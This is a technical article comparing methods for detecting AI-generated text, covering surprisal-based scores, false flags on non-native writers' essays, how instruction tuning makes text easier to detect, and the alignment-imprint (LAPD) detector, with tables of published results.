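| Mean surprisal | 3.0 bits | 4.0 bits | Complaint |
| Fast-DetectGPT | −0.6 | 1.7 | Story |
| Binoculars | 3.0 / 2.8 ≈ 1.07 | 4.0 / 5.8 ≈ 0.69 | Story |

Mean surprisal ranks the texts in the wrong order because the story is about something odd. The other two scores rank them correctly because the chatbot's words, though surprising, were less surprising than most of the alternatives. The correction is only partial, because the first mention of the owl may be far more surprising than expected and neither formula adjusts for that. But a strange subject is introduced only once, and then it is context for hundreds of later tokens.

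The real capybara passage behaved the same way. Its mean surprisal under Falcon was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected surprisal of about 3.0. DetectGPT classified the passage as human.

### How surprisal varies through a text

All these scores reduce a text to an average or a total, which hides how surprisal varies within it. The tokens in "The soup was cold." had surprisals of 2, 7, 1, 4 and 1 bits, but a sentence with 3 bits at every token would have the same mean. Basani and Chen built DivEye on the idea that human writing mixes predictable stretches with bursts of surprise, while machine text is more even.

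DivEye computes nine features from each token's surprisal (Sₜ), the change in surprisal from the previous token (ΔSₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁), and the change in that change (Δ²Sₜ = ΔSₜ − ΔSₜ₋₁). For the soup sentence, ΔS is 5, −6, 3, −3 and Δ²S is −11, 9, −6. For the even sentence, both are zero throughout.

| Computed from | Features | What they describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | Mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis | Overall level, spread, lopsidedness, share of extreme values |
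| ΔS | Mean, variance | Drift and size of the jumps between neighbouring tokens |
| Δ²S | Variance, entropy, autocorrelation | How erratic the jumps are and whether they cluster |

A small trained classifier then combines the features. On a mixed benchmark of many generators and subjects, the four features of S alone gave an AUROC of 0.82, and all nine gave 0.88. Dropping the entropy of Δ²S lowered the AUROC the most, by 0.026, while dropping mean surprisal lowered it by 0.001. Mean surprisal may still be informative, since the other features may carry much of the same information.

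The mean of ΔS, the change in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, can't measure rhythm. The changes add up to the last surprisal minus the first, so the mean depends only on those two values and the length of the text. Any help it gives in detection may come from how the texts in a dataset begin or where someone cut them off.

DivEye detected 93.6% of the machine-generated texts in RAID, a large benchmark, at a false positive rate of 5%, while Binoculars detected 79.0%. Some of that advantage may come from DivEye's training on RAID's labelled examples, which Binoculars doesn't use.

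### When human writing is predictable

Comparing surprisal with its expected value corrects for a predictable subject, but a detector can still misclassify human text as machine-generated if the writer keeps choosing the expected word. People may do this often if they have a small vocabulary, follow a template or quote a famous text.

The best-known evidence comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

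The two groups differ in more than their first language, so the researchers also changed the essays' vocabulary directly. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, the average false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. This result is ambiguous because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so flagging them was no longer clearly an error. But when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell from 61% to 12%. Machine rewriting alone can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions, but the predictability of the wording can.

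Other measurements differ widely:

| Human texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOEFL essays | Seven detectors, average | 61% | Liang and colleagues |
| American eighth-grade essays | Seven detectors, average | 5% | Liang and colleagues |
| The same TOEFL essays | Plagramme, a commercial detector | 23% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| The same American essays | Plagramme | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
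| Czech essays by non-native speakers | Plagramme | 2% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Czech essays by native schoolchildren | Plagramme | 1% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| English learners' essays from a web forum | Binoculars | 0.3% | Hans and colleagues |
| Eleven famous texts | Binoculars | 3 of 11 | Hans and colleagues |

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the TOEFL result by pointing out that the seven detectors did not include their own, DetectGPT. They present the finding as an argument for zero-shot methods, which they say generalise well to any text from the generator. But that claim is about catching machine text, and it is little evidence of how often DetectGPT would flag a human learner's writing. Bao and colleagues accept that their Fast-DetectGPT may share the bias and suggest scoring models trained on more varied text, but offer no measurement.

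Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the forum essays, and the same share after the grammar was corrected. This is reassuring about those writers, but correcting grammar does little to change a limited vocabulary, which was the suspected cause. The result also seems inconsistent with the 68% accuracy that Basani and Chen measured for Binoculars on learners' essays, though they set the detector up on different data.

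Second-language writing isn't always more predictable than native writing. Al Ali and colleagues confirmed that the TOEFL essays had lower mean surprisal than the American ones, 2.50 against 2.99. In Czech, however, non-native speakers' essays had higher surprisal than those of native schoolchildren, 3.48 against 3.19. A small vocabulary lowers surprisal, while spelling and grammar mistakes raise it, and Czech has many word endings for learners to get wrong. Low surprisal also doesn't explain every false flag. Plagramme wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, even though its scores on the English essays had almost no correlation with surprisal. The study tested no detector based on surprisal, so it doesn't establish whether Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT would be biased against the Czech learners.

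In the one direct test, formulaic prose was easier to classify than one might expect. On provisions from legal contracts, Basani and Chen measured an accuracy of 92% for Binoculars, 95% for Fast-DetectGPT and 99% for DivEye. They suggest that contracts, despite their rigid structure, contain sharp peaks of specialised information.

Errors on memorised text are harder to excuse. The three famous texts that Binoculars flagged as machine-generated were the US Constitution, the "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the series *Cosmos*. The Constitution had a mean surprisal of only 0.67. Its expected surprisal was also low, at 0.88, but the ratio was still 0.76, well inside the machine range. Hans and colleagues regard this as consistent with the score's purpose of measuring how likely a language model would be to produce the text. Flagging such text may suit someone checking for plagiarism,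 but it would mislead anyone trying to establish who wrote it.

### When machine writing is surprising

A detector can also make the opposite error and mistake machine text for human text because the prompt produced something unusual. Hans and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-2-13B-chat to write in several styles, including a pirate's. The pirate style had the largest effect, and even then the share of machine texts caught fell by only one percentage point. Dividing by expected surprisal seems to handle a change of style about as well as a change of subject.

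A change of generator may matter more. Binoculars detected 89.6% of existing GPT-4 answers in the Open Orca collection. When the researchers generated new answers in March 2024 from a sample of the collection's prompts, it detected 125 of 129 from Gemini 1.0 Pro but only 54 of 129 from GPT-4. Both sets of GPT-4 answers used Open Orca prompts, so unusual prompts probably don't explain the drop. A different model version or different sampling settings could, but the paper doesn't identify a cause.

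## Is text easier to detect after tuning than before it?

Text is easier to detect after tuning in most direct comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the detector. Some detectors miss nearly all of a base model's text but catch most of what the same model writes after tuning, while others do about equally well on both. Tuning also changes the length of a model's answers and how researchers have to prompt it, and either change could explain part of the gap.

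### One model at three stages

Xu and Zubiaga collected text from Llama-7B before tuning, after SFT and after PPO. They ran it through Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero, a commercial trained classifier, on two tasks. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Detector | Untuned | After SFT | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
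| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero both got better at detecting text written in response to instructions at every stage of tuning. On answers to questions from the Stack Exchange websites, Fast-DetectGPT got worse and GPTZero performed about as well at the end as at the start. Only one of the paper's two tasks therefore supports its main finding that RLHF makes text easier to detect.

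Each AUROC comes from only 100 machine texts and 100 human ones, so its standard error is 0.02 to 0.04 by a common approximation. The rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is about two standard errors of the difference and could be partly noise.

The human texts are a bigger problem. For the question task, Xu and Zubiaga used Stack Exchange answers. For the instruction task, they used experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the machine texts dealt with everyday matters such as the right soil for a cactus. A detector could have been distinguishing topics rather than human and machine writing. That makes the individual AUROCs on the instruction task hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain the trend, because the human texts came from the same source at all three stages.

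The two tasks also differ in their training data. For instructions, the example answers came from text-davinci-003, and the preferences came from language models imitating human raters. For questions, Llama trained on answers that people had written and voted on. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose only on the instruction task, where the model had learned from machine text. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that Llama may have picked up habits of machine writing from its training examples. If so, some of the apparent effect of preference tuning comes from copying another assistant. The evidence is thin, since the question task also mixes prose with computer code, and GPTZero did improve there after SFT.

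### Longer answers

Untuned Llama often wrote very little. Its answer to the cactus question is six words long, compared with 35 after SFT and 85 after PPO. Across the instruction task, SFT roughly tripled answer length and PPO increased it further. The answers also got better, with an automatic judge preferring them to a GPT-4 model's 1% of the time before tuning and 21% after PPO.

Fast-DetectGPT works better on longer texts. The numerator of its score, expected surprisal minus actual surprisal, grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation it is divided by grows only with the square root of that number. If every token is equally informative on average, tripling the length of a machine text multiplies its expected score by √3, or about 1.7. If human texts also average zero and both kinds of score follow bell curves of the same width, tripling the length would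 by itself raise an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, close to the 0.80 measured after SFT. Reaching 0.91 through length alone would take answers about eight times as long as the untuned ones.

The calculation's assumptions favor the length explanation. When Xu and Zubiaga grouped the texts by length, both detectors did better on longer ones, but Fast-DetectGPT's performance varied much less with length than GPTZero's. Length therefore probably explains less of Fast-DetectGPT's improvement than the calculation implies.

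Their other explanation, repetition, overlaps with the first. The share of distinct word sequences in the output fell from 0.42 to 0.24 after SFT and to 0.18 after PPO, but it tends to fall in longer texts because common phrases recur. A measure of how similar the answers were in meaning barely changed (0.06, 0.09 and 0.07).

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides a much larger comparison, in which the tuned text is shorter. It includes about half a million texts, not counting deliberately altered copies, generated by 11 models in eight genres from recipes to news. Two of the open models, Mistral 7B and MPT 30B, appear in both a base and an official chat version. Chat tuning cut the average length from 370 tokens to 288 for Mistral and from 379 to 219 for MPT. It also made both models less repetitive on the benchmark's measure. If length and repetition were the main causes, the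 chat text should have been harder to detect.

For most detectors it was easier. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts and measured the percentage of machine texts it caught:

| Detector | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | MPT, base | MPT, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 70.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 58.2 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
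| GLTR | 49.1 | 75.4 | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 85.9 |
| Winston (commercial) | 46.1 | 94.9 | 24.8 | 79.2 |
| Originality (commercial) | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 76.2 |
| Classifier trained on ChatGPT text | 17.7 | 69.9 | 17.8 | 53.3 |
| Classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 45.7 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 45.9 |

The third pair of models came from Cohere. Across all 12 detectors and all three pairs, the chat version was easier to detect in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions all involve MPT. Two come from classifiers trained on GPT-2 text (the table includes the smaller one), and the other comes from LLMDet, the weakest detector overall.

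Chat text was also more predictable than base text. Measured with LLaMA 7B, average perplexity was 4.3 for Mistral's chat text and 7.7 for its base text. For MPT, the figures were 7.1 and 14.0, and human text averaged 9.1. MPT's base text was less predictable than human writing on average, which may be why Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught less than half of it.

Some of these figures are low partly because half of the Mistral and MPT texts were generated with a rule that discourages repeated tokens, which sharply lowers detection. The base and chat versions used the same mix of sampling rules, so the comparison between them is fair, but the base text would have been easier to catch under ordinary sampling. The Cohere texts were generated without the rule, and Binoculars caught about 95% of them from each version. GPTZero's rate on Cohere still rose from 43.9% to 74.6%. The Cohere pair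 is hard to interpret because the non-chat model, Command, was probably already trained to follow instructions, as its name suggests.

Sampling can make text detectable even without tuning, because many common settings exclude the least likely tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates, from five open models and three kinds of text, that such settings exclude 8% to 18% of the tokens people choose. A base model sampled this way can't write everything a person would, so comparing it with a tuned model under different settings would confuse the effects of sampling and tuning.

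### The same opening for both models

Dugan and colleagues used slightly different prompts for the base and chat versions of Mistral and MPT. They asked the chat models to write, for example, the abstract of a paper with a certain title, but gave the base models a line announcing that the full text of that abstract followed. The difference is hard to avoid, but announcing a published document may also make the output look more like one.

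Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave both versions of a model the same openings. They took 256 human passages and 256 machine-written ones, mostly news, encyclopedia articles and other documents, and cut each to its first sentence. Each model continued every opening once. The researchers then scored only the new text with GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector. The table gives the average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned to Llama-3-8B's continuations of the human openings:

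| Detector | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for machine-written openings and for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Continuations of human openings looked slightly more human than continuations of machine-written ones, but tuning had a much larger effect.

The average probability that a detector assigns to a set of texts limits what its detection rate can be. If the average probability of being human-written is 98.8%, at most 2.4% of the texts can score below 50%, even if all the others score 100%. At that threshold, Pangram would have missed at least 97.6% of the base model's continuations. By the same reasoning, GPTZero would have missed at least 93.4%.

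Low surprisal can't fully explain Pangram's results, because Pangram is a neural classifier that does not use perplexity, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much surprisal varies through a text, although Xu and colleagues class both products as trained neural classifiers.

Both models continued the same openings, but this task is more natural for a base model, which learns to continue documents, than for an assistant, which mostly learns to reply to people. Xu and colleagues also tested tuned models after further training on web text, which restored much of the human appearance, so the difference in task is unlikely to account for the whole gap. They report no false positive rate or AUROC, so the experiment doesn't establish how well either detector would separate these continuations from human text at a different threshold.

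Commercial detectors also change quickly. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of Pangram two months after the experiment appeared. It reports that the new version misses 0.34% of machine texts and wrongly flags about four human texts in 100,000. The miss rate depends on which generators are in the test set, so the detector could still miss almost all base-model text if the test set contained little of it.

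### Detectors that have seen base text

DivEye, by contrast, detects text from base models accurately. Basani and Chen tested it on text from eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, across several subject areas and sampling settings. Its accuracy was 97.33% on the base model, the lowest of the eight, and 100% on the variants with DPO or reasoning training. They conclude that tuning makes text more detectable.

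The difference is in the same direction as in the other studies, but it is tiny. The researchers held back a quarter of the texts for testing and describe a dataset of 600. If that means 600 texts per variant, 97.33% is 146 correct out of 150, and the gap between base and tuned text is four errors. Even if both were equally detectable, a split of four errors to none would occur about one time in eight.

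The high accuracy on base text is the more important result. It seems to contradict the experiment with GPTZero and Pangram, but DivEye had the advantage of being trained on text from the same base model. Basani and Chen trained one detector on human writing and the other three quarters of the texts from all eight variants. GPTZero and Pangram were probably trained mostly on the output of assistants, since that is what their customers want to catch.

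Pangram's account of how its product works fits this explanation. The company says its classifier also works on new models because they tend to inherit much of their predecessors' style and voice. A base model hasn't had the training that produces an assistant's style, so the classifier has less to recognise.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) finds that instruction-tuned models write dense, noun-heavy prose even when the prompt calls for an informal style. The researchers prompted models with extracts from genres such as television scripts and academic articles, then compared the grammar and vocabulary of the results with human writing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the differences were largest for instruction-tuned models. Language models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did.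 A classifier can learn to recognise a habit like this without measuring surprisal.

Two of the RAID detectors come close to a controlled test of how training data affects detection. Both are classifiers built on the same language model, RoBERTa-Base, but one was trained on GPT-2's output and the other on ChatGPT's. On text from GPT-2, a base model, the GPT-2-trained classifier caught 84% and the ChatGPT-trained one 37%. With Mistral, chat tuning raised the ChatGPT-trained classifier's detection rate from 17.7% to 69.9% and the GPT-2-trained classifier's from 45.7% to 65.9%. With MPT, tuning tripled the ChatGPT-trained classifier's rate and slightly lowered the GPT-2-trained classifier's.

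So the training examples explain much of the gap in detectability between base and tuned text, but not all of it. A classifier trained only on base text still detected Mistral's chat output more easily than Mistral's base output. The chat output's lower surprisal is one possible explanation, but the RAID figures can't confirm or rule it out.

Base text must contain some feature that a trained detector can find, and that feature need not be low surprisal. Basani and Chen also tested DivEye on 500 texts made of random tokens, which are about as surprising as text can be, and it classified nearly all of them as machine-written. A detector trained on suitable examples can learn that the wrong kind of irregularity is as suspicious as too little irregularity, so it could detect a base model's text even when the average surprisal is close to that of human writing.

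The advantage shrinks when the training examples come from other generators. DivEye's AUROC was 0.97 on text from GPT-J, a base model included in its training data, and 0.86 on text from BLOOM-7B, a base model that was not included. A score of 0.86 is still well above chance, so DivEye's features carry over to some extent. A business or school that wants to catch base-model text would need a detector trained on a broad range of it, and results for one base model would not reliably predict results for another.

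### When another model does the scoring

Zero-shot detectors aren't trained on examples of machine text, but they can also fail on base models. On the same benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-J and 0.54 for BLOOM-7B, and it caught only 14% of BLOOM-7B's texts. These scores seem surprisingly low compared with Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC of 0.99 on five base models in its original paper, or DetectGPT's 0.95 on news articles by GPT-NeoX.

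The likely explanation is the scoring model. In the earlier tests, each generator scored its own text. Basani and Chen's comparison of scoring models covers six of them, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and none is GPT-J or BLOOM. A stand-in makes base text look more human for a reason that a short formula brings out. If a generator g writes the text and a model p scores it, the average surprisal per token is

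H(g) + KL(g‖p)

H(g) is the generator's entropy, and the second term is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the text. When Fast-DetectGPT uses p for both of its roles, it compares this sum with H(p), the average surprisal p would assign to tokens sampled from itself. The lower the sum is relative to H(p), the more machine-written the text looks to the detector. When a model scores its own text, the sum equals H(p), and detection depends on human text having a higher average surprisal.

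Take some invented figures, with a scoring model whose entropy is 3 bits per token:

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence from the scoring model | Average surprisal | Compared with the expected 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scoring model itself | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | Equal |
| Another base model | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | Higher |
| A tuned model | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Lower |

The second base model's entropy is as high as the scoring model's, but the two models assign high probability to different tokens. This makes the second model's text more surprising to the scoring model than expected, as human text usually is. The tuned model's probabilities differ even more from the scoring model's, but its low entropy outweighs the difference. Yang and colleagues measured drops in entropy of 1 to 2.3 bits per token after tuning, so a margin of this size is plausible. A stand-in for the generator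 can therefore work well for detecting text from assistants and fail on text from base models, even though the generator's own probabilities would identify both.

Fast-DetectGPT did poorly throughout Basani and Chen's tests, not only on base text. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four other test sets, which mix text from many models. Its AUROC on base text was therefore 0.11 to 0.22 lower, a much smaller gap than the drop from 0.99 suggests. Other statistics did better on the GPT-J texts, with an AUROC of 0.83 for entropy alone and 0.69 for Binoculars.

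Changing the scoring model can change detection results as much as tuning the generator does. Liu and colleagues ran the same detectors on DetectRL, scoring text once with small Gemma-2 models and once with small Llama-3.2 models. With the Llama models, Binoculars' average score, which combines AUROC and F1 over many tests, rose from 78 to 88 out of 100. Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 68 to 60, and its AUROC in the tests with altered human writing dropped from 0.90 to 0.61. A base-model result from one paper and a tuned-model result from another are therefore comparable only if both used the same scoring model.

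Choosing a scoring model from the generator's own family does not reliably improve detection. Liu and colleagues' detector, which compares a tuned model with its base version, had an AUROC of 0.99 on Llama-2-70B's text when it used Llama models. *CrisisFake* (2026) tests detectors on disaster-related text of the kind found on social media. Its machine texts came from a Qwen model, but Qwen did worst of the five families that the researchers tried as scoring models for Fast-DetectGPT, with an AUROC of 0.42. Gemma did best, at 0.52, barely better than guessing.

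RAID largely avoids this problem because each detector used the same scoring model for base and chat text. But even a fixed scoring model may suit one kind of text better than the other. Binoculars, for example, normally scores text with a tuned model, Falcon-7B-Instruct. If tuned models from different families produce similar wording, Falcon-7B-Instruct will assign especially high probability to another assistant's text, and some of Binoculars' improvement on chat text may come from that similarity.

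## Do detectors pick up low surprisal or the change made by tuning?

If assistants from different companies share habits of wording, a detector could recognise their text without relying on low surprisal. It would measure how much more probable the text is under a tuned model than under its base model. It could then flag an odd story written in an assistant's style, even if both models gave it a low probability, without flagging plain human sentences merely because both models gave them a high one.

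Tests favour the change made by tuning on some collections of text and low surprisal on others, and the most accurate score in those tests combines the two.

### The alignment imprint

In *Alignment Imprint*, Wu and colleagues apply the reweighting formula twice, once for each stage of tuning. For a text x, let V(x) be the hidden quality score that represents the style of the example answers, and R(x) the reward from preference tuning. Then

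log P_SFT(x) = log P_base(x) + V(x) − log Z₁

log P_tuned(x) = log P_SFT(x) + R(x)/β − log Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the totals that make the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the first line into the second gives

log P_tuned(x) − log P_base(x) = R(x)/β + V(x) − C

with C = log Z₁ + log Z₂. The left side is the alignment imprint. Anyone can compute it from a public pair of models, without knowing the reward or the training data. If the formula holds, the imprint is high for texts that suit the raters' preferences and the style of the example answers.

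The argument has a gap because C is constant only for a fixed prompt. Each prompt has its own Z₁ and Z₂, and a detector usually has the answer without the prompt. A detector can score every text as if the prompt were empty, but tuning teaches a model to answer real prompts, so it affects the model's probabilities for text without a prompt only indirectly. The derivation is a good reason to try the score, but only experiments can establish how well it works.

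### What the subtraction cancels

A word's imprint, in bits, is its surprisal under the base model minus its surprisal under the tuned model. Suppose the word "owl" has a probability of 1/4,096 under both models. Its surprisal is 12 bits, enough to make a detector that averages surprisal classify a short story as human, but its imprint is zero. If tuning has raised the probability of the next word in a stock phrase from 1/64 to 1/8, that word's imprint is 3 bits. A subject that makes words harder to predict doesn't affect the imprint as long as it raises their surprisal equally under both models.

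Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, gives a similar explanation for the weakness of plain likelihood. The best statistical test of whether a machine wrote a text divides the text's probability under machine writing by its probability under human writing. Likelihood from a single model is a proxy for only the numerator, so a detector that relies on it misclassifies polished human prose as machine-written.

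Smirnov measured how often different scores rank a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal human one. A score with no preference would do so 50% of the time. Average log-likelihood did so 68% of the time, log-rank 91%, Binoculars 45% and Fast-DetectGPT 33%. Smirnov did not test the imprint, but it has the form of the full ratio, with the tuned model standing in for machine writing and the base model for human writing.

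The formula for average surprisal under a stand-in model makes the contrast between the two accounts exact. Text from a generator g has an average surprisal of H(g) + KL(g‖base) under the base model and H(g) + KL(g‖tuned) under the tuned one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average imprint per token:

KL(g‖base) − KL(g‖tuned)

The generator's entropy, H(g), has dropped out. What remains is positive if the generator's predictions are closer to the tuned model's than to the base model's. Some invented figures, in bits per token, illustrate the difference:

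| Generator | Entropy | Divergence from base model | Divergence from tuned model | Surprisal under base model | Imprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another base model | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| A predictable assistant | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| A more varied assistant | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | +0.4 |

The varied assistant looks even more human than the other base model when measured by surprisal, but exactly like the predictable assistant when measured by the imprint of tuning. The two measures are harder to separate in real models, since a change in entropy would normally change the divergences too.

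In practice, the imprint is often negative even for machine text. A tuned model concentrates its probability on a narrow range of wordings, so tuning makes most texts less probable, and it tends to lower the probability of human texts more.

### The difference against likelihood alone

The clearest comparison uses one pair of models, Llama-2-7B and its tuned version, on three kinds of text. The machine texts came from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wu and colleagues built up their score piece by piece and measured the AUROC at each step:

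| Score | News | Stories | Scientific abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood, base model | 0.696 | 0.892 | 0.821 |
| Log-likelihood, tuned model | 0.700 | 0.873 | 0.792 |
| Difference between the two (the imprint) | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.977 |
| Difference, weighted | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.980 |
| Difference, weighted and standardised (LAPD) | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

Likelihoods under the two models detect machine-generated text about equally well, and neither is much use on news. Yet the difference between the two likelihoods separates human from machine news almost perfectly, so it reflects something that either likelihood alone mostly misses.

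The advantage is larger at a low false positive rate. With thresholds set to flag 0.5% of human texts, log-likelihood from another tuned model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, caught an average of 12.5% of the machine texts, while the imprint caught 69.9%.

But plain likelihood is the weakest version of the low-surprisal account. On the same texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.954 and Binoculars 0.975, compared with 0.957 for the imprint. Comparing surprisal with its expected value therefore works about as well as comparing two models.

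The two approaches are also similar. Wu and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars using a tuned Falcon model to score the text and its base version to supply the alternatives. The expected surprisal is then roughly what base-model text would have under the tuned model. A text with lower surprisal than that is more typical of the tuned model than the base model's choices would be, which is close to what the imprint measures. Good results from this version of Binoculars therefore support both accounts.

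### How LAPD weights the tokens

LAPD stands for Log-likelihood Alignment Preference Discrepancy. It multiplies each token's imprint by the token's surprisal under the tuned model before adding up the results:

S(x) = Σ [−log P_tuned(xₜ)] × [log P_tuned(xₜ) − log P_base(xₜ)]

Take a text of two words, one of which tuning has made a little more probable and the other a little less:

| Word | Surprisal, base | Surprisal, tuned | Imprint | Weighted imprint |
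| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock word | 2 bits | 1 bit | +1 | +1 |
| Unusual word | 5 bits | 6 bits | −1 | −6 |
| Total | 7 bits | 7 bits | 0 | −5 |

The plain imprint is zero, but the weighted score is clearly negative because the unusual word counts six times as much as the stock one. A writer who often chooses words that tuning has discouraged gets a very low total. Wu and colleagues say that people choose such words mostly where the tuned model is least confident, and that assistants choose them less often.

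They also say the weighting reduces noise, since small changes in a low probability cause large swings in its logarithm. That explanation fits the formula poorly, because multiplying by surprisal gives improbable words more weight and so would amplify these swings.

The second step standardises the result as Fast-DetectGPT does. LAPD subtracts the average weighted score expected for tokens drawn from the base model at the same positions, then divides by the standard deviation of that score. This corrects for the length of the text and for how much the two models' predictions generally differ on that kind of text.

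Standardising seems to matter more than weighting. On news, weighting lowered the AUROC slightly and standardising then raised it by 0.030. On stories, weighting added 0.030 and standardising a further 0.039. On abstracts, they added 0.004 and 0.012. The comparison has no standardised but unweighted version, so weighting might add little to the final score. Weighting also brings surprisal back into the calculation, which makes LAPD a better detector than the imprint but a less direct test of the rival account.

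### Where subtraction loses evidence

Wu and colleagues prove that, for long texts, a standardised version of the imprint detects machine text at least as well as Fast-DetectGPT. They assume that the tuned model gives machine text a higher average log-probability than human text, and that the base model gives both the same average, apart from a per-token difference that becomes negligible as the text gets longer. The second assumption means that low surprisal under the base model is useless for detection.

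The results table contradicts that second assumption. Base likelihood has an AUROC of 0.70 on news, 0.82 on abstracts and 0.89 on stories, all above the roughly 0.5 expected if it were useless.

The score can still be useful when the assumption is false, but subtraction then removes part of the gap between machine and human texts. Suppose machine texts have lower surprisal than human texts by 0.5 bits per token under the tuned model and by 0.3 under the base model. Subtraction reduces the gap from 0.5 bits to 0.2. If differences in subject matter give the original scores a standard deviation of 1 bit, the original gap is half a standard deviation. If subtraction shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 bits, the remaining gap is a full standard deviation and detection improves. If it shrinks the standard deviation only to 0.5 bits, the gap is 0.4 standard deviations and detection gets worse.

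Both outcomes seem to occur in practice. On stories, where base likelihood was already a good guide, subtracting it added only 0.04 to the AUROC, compared with 0.27 on news. The range is wider across the larger benchmarks, from each of which Wu and colleagues drew 2,000 texts:

| Benchmark | Likelihood (Falcon) | Binoculars (Llama 2 pair) | Imprint (Llama 2 pair) | LAPD (Llama 2 pair) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
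| M4 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| RealDet | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| RAID | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DetectRL, several generators | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DetectRL, several subject areas | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The imprint does worse than likelihood on M4 and RealDet, where likelihood does best. On the DetectRL texts from several subject areas, likelihood is no better than guessing and the imprint is nearly perfect. This pattern is expected if subtraction removes both the noise from subject matter and the evidence from low surprisal. However, the likelihood figures come from Falcon-7B-Instruct, so the different scoring model may explain part of each gap.

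The imprint may also be harder to detect on M4. The dataset covers several languages, and its generators include Dolly and BLOOMz, early models with instruction training but no preference tuning. A ratio from an English-centred chat model might be a poor match for both the non-English text and the text from these early models. Binoculars scored 0.87 on M4 with the same Llama pair, so the pair isn't the whole problem.

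### Why a pair from 2023 recognises newer models

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, about a year and a half before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Llama pair's imprint still separated Claude's texts from human ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 on news, 0.88 on stories and 0.98 on abstracts. This is possible because KL(g‖base) − KL(g‖tuned) is positive whenever Claude is closer to Llama 2's chat model than to its base model, even if Claude doesn't closely resemble the chat model.

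That would follow if companies tune their models towards similar answers. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) suggest in *ReMoDetect* that tuned models are trained in much the same way, whereas human texts come from people with very different backgrounds. This is plausible because developers all reward clear, polite and well-organised answers, and some train on other assistants' output.

Mixed pairs offer a partial test. Wu and colleagues replaced one half of the Llama pair with a model from another family and measured the AUROC on the two DetectRL sets:

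| Base model | Tuned model | Several generators | Several subject areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Falcon | Llama 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-J | Llama 2 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 | Falcon | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 | GPT-J | 0.50 | 0.43 |

They conclude that the two models must come from the same family, because otherwise differences in pretraining also affect the ratio. Mixing families lowered the average over all five test sets by 0.09 to 0.30. But on DetectRL the drop is small as long as the tuned model is Llama 2's. Something specific to that model seems to account for much of the performance, perhaps its heavier tuning, since it went through RLHF and Falcon-7B-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B also wrote some of the DetectRL texts, which gives the smaller Llama 2 model an advantage.

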